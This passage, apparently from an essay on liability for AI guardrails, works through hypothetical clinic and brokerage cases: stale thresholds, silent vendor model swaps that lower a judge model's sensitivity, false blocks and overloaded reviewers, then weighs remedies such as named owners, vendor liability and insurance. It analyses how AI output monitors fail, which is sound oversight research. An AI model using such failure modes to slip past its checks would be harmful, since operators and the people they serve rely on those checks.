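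A threshold that once seemed acceptable may no longer be when a clinic's patients change, even if the guardrail is as accurate as before. Suppose a clinic sets its threshold when 50 of every 1,000 patients asking about painkillers take blood thinners. It then opens a heart clinic, and the number rises to 200. If the model wrongly recommends ibuprofen to a tenth of these patients and the guardrail misses a fifth of those drafts, the number of dangerous replies the guardrail passes rises from one to four per 1,000.

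The engineer may not know about the heart clinic, and the manager who opened it may not know that the guardrail has a threshold. This is the best example of a gap inside one organisation, since neither has all the relevant facts. The clinic can still be liable because it should have put together what each of them knew.

A vendor silently replaces the model behind the brokerage's judge, keeping the same name, and sensitivity falls from 90% to 75%. The guardrail now passes 50 violations a week instead of 20. The vendor knows that it changed the model but not how the change affected the screening of the brokerage's messages. The brokerage can measure the effect if it regularly reruns a frozen test set. With 100 violations in the set, misses would rise from about 10 to 25, which is hard to overlook. With only 20, misses would rise from about two to five, which could be chance.

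The brokerage can block more messages or send them to people for review, but only the vendor can restore the old model. Customers will still seek compensation from the brokerage. A contract can give the brokerage more control over that risk by requiring the vendor to give notice of changes, provide a fixed model version, and keep the old version available while the brokerage tests the new one.

Suppose the guardrail warns the physician about warfarin, displays the chart entry and gives her enough time, and she approves the ibuprofen reply anyway. It is fair to hold her responsible under the test Crootof and colleagues propose. If the software instead shows only a score of 0.62 and she has 60 drafts waiting, the clinic bears more of the responsibility.

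The patient can often claim against the clinic in either case, because employers are generally liable for employees' negligence at work. This is less certain if the physician is an independent contractor. The clinic's insurer may pay the patient, but only the physician can lose her medical licence.

A false block stops a correct reply. For example, the model writes, "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin", but a crude rule blocks every reply that mentions both drugs. The patient hears nothing and takes the ibuprofen. Unlike Moffatt, she can't claim that she was misled, because she never received a statement. She would have to show that the clinic was negligent in not answering and that a timely answer would have prevented the harm.

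The clinic's patient may not know that a correct reply existed. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay normally gets a letter explaining how to appeal, so she knows there is a decision to challenge. The view that the operator is always responsible is weakest here, even though the clinic fully controlled the rule.

### Remedies and their drawbacks

Naming one owner for each check would help most with the outdated threshold. The owner would approve changes, receive audit results and hear about new products or types of patient. But the owner could become another person who takes the blame without much control. Elish describes how US aviation rules make the pilot the final authority, and courts have upheld this even though software controls most of the flight. An owner who can't pay for an audit or switch off the guardrail would be in a similar position, so the job should come with a budget and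 the power to stop messages.

Organisational duties suit failures in which no single person knew enough. Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case. A private brokerage has no equivalent public process, but it could have someone independent of the business examine its evidence before launch. A fine on the company may have little effect if the manager who cut the audit budget has already earned a bonus, so organisational duties work better alongside a named owner than in place of one.

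Greater vendor liability would address the silent update. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider argues that contractual limits on liability distance AI makers from the harm their products cause and make it harder for injured people to recover their losses. The article proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it.

In an invented example, the vendor's update lets through 30 additional violations a week for ten weeks, and 15 of the 300 customers lose $8,000 each, for a total of $120,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of $60,000, the brokerage bears at least half the loss. If the contract excludes liability for customers' losses, as some do, the brokerage bears the full $120,000.

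Making the vendor pay for every error would be unfair, however, because the brokerage may have written the rubric, chosen the threshold and supplied the labels. Vendors might also respond to such a rule by forbidding customers to correct the guardrail. It makes more sense to hold the vendor liable for changes it didn't announce and error rates it misstated, and the brokerage liable for its own settings and labels. Cases where both contributed would still be hard to decide, and the traces that could settle them may be split between the two companies.

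EU law is moving towards vendor liability for some kinds of harm. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers defects caused by updates the manufacturer controls. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers physical injury but not purely financial loss, so it could help the patient who bleeds but not the customer who loses money on the fund. The patient would still have to prove that the software was defective and caused her injury.

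Insurance can pay an injured person when the operator or vendor can't. It can also reward good testing, because an insurer needs error rates to set a price. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover through the start-up Armilla for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. To show that performance had fallen, an operator would need a reliable measurement from before the policy started.

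But insurance cover may be narrow. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, to exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies. Some penalties are also uninsurable. The UK's FCA, for example, forbids firms to insure against its fines. Insurance also doesn't repair a guardrail, and it could even reduce the operator's reason to look for faults if the premium stays the same whatever the audit finds.

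Evidence that reviewers had the time and authority to refuse would help distinguish a careless reviewer from an overloaded one. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) compares the hours available for review with the total hours the items need. If careful review of the brokerage's 670 flagged messages takes 90 hours and its reviewers have 24, they can properly review only about 27% of them. Naito's model is theoretical, but it draws on evidence from patent offices. When promotion left examiners with less time per application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid.

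Naito writes mainly about institutions such as patent offices, which can't control how many applications people submit. A brokerage can limit how many messages its model drafts, so if its reviewers have too much to read, the brokerage is largely responsible. It should record the hours available for review, the number of messages, how often reviewers stop a message and whether it penalises reviewers who stop many.

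These records can mislead too. A reviewer can leave a message open while she makes coffee, and an employer could use the long viewing time to argue that she had enough time to find the error. An average of 1.2 seconds would be strong evidence that nobody read the messages, but an average of two minutes doesn't prove that anyone read them carefully. The brokerage can compare the times with the reviewers' results on planted violations. If most reviewers miss the same violations despite having enough time, the brokerage should look for a fault in the rubric or the display before blaming the reviewers.
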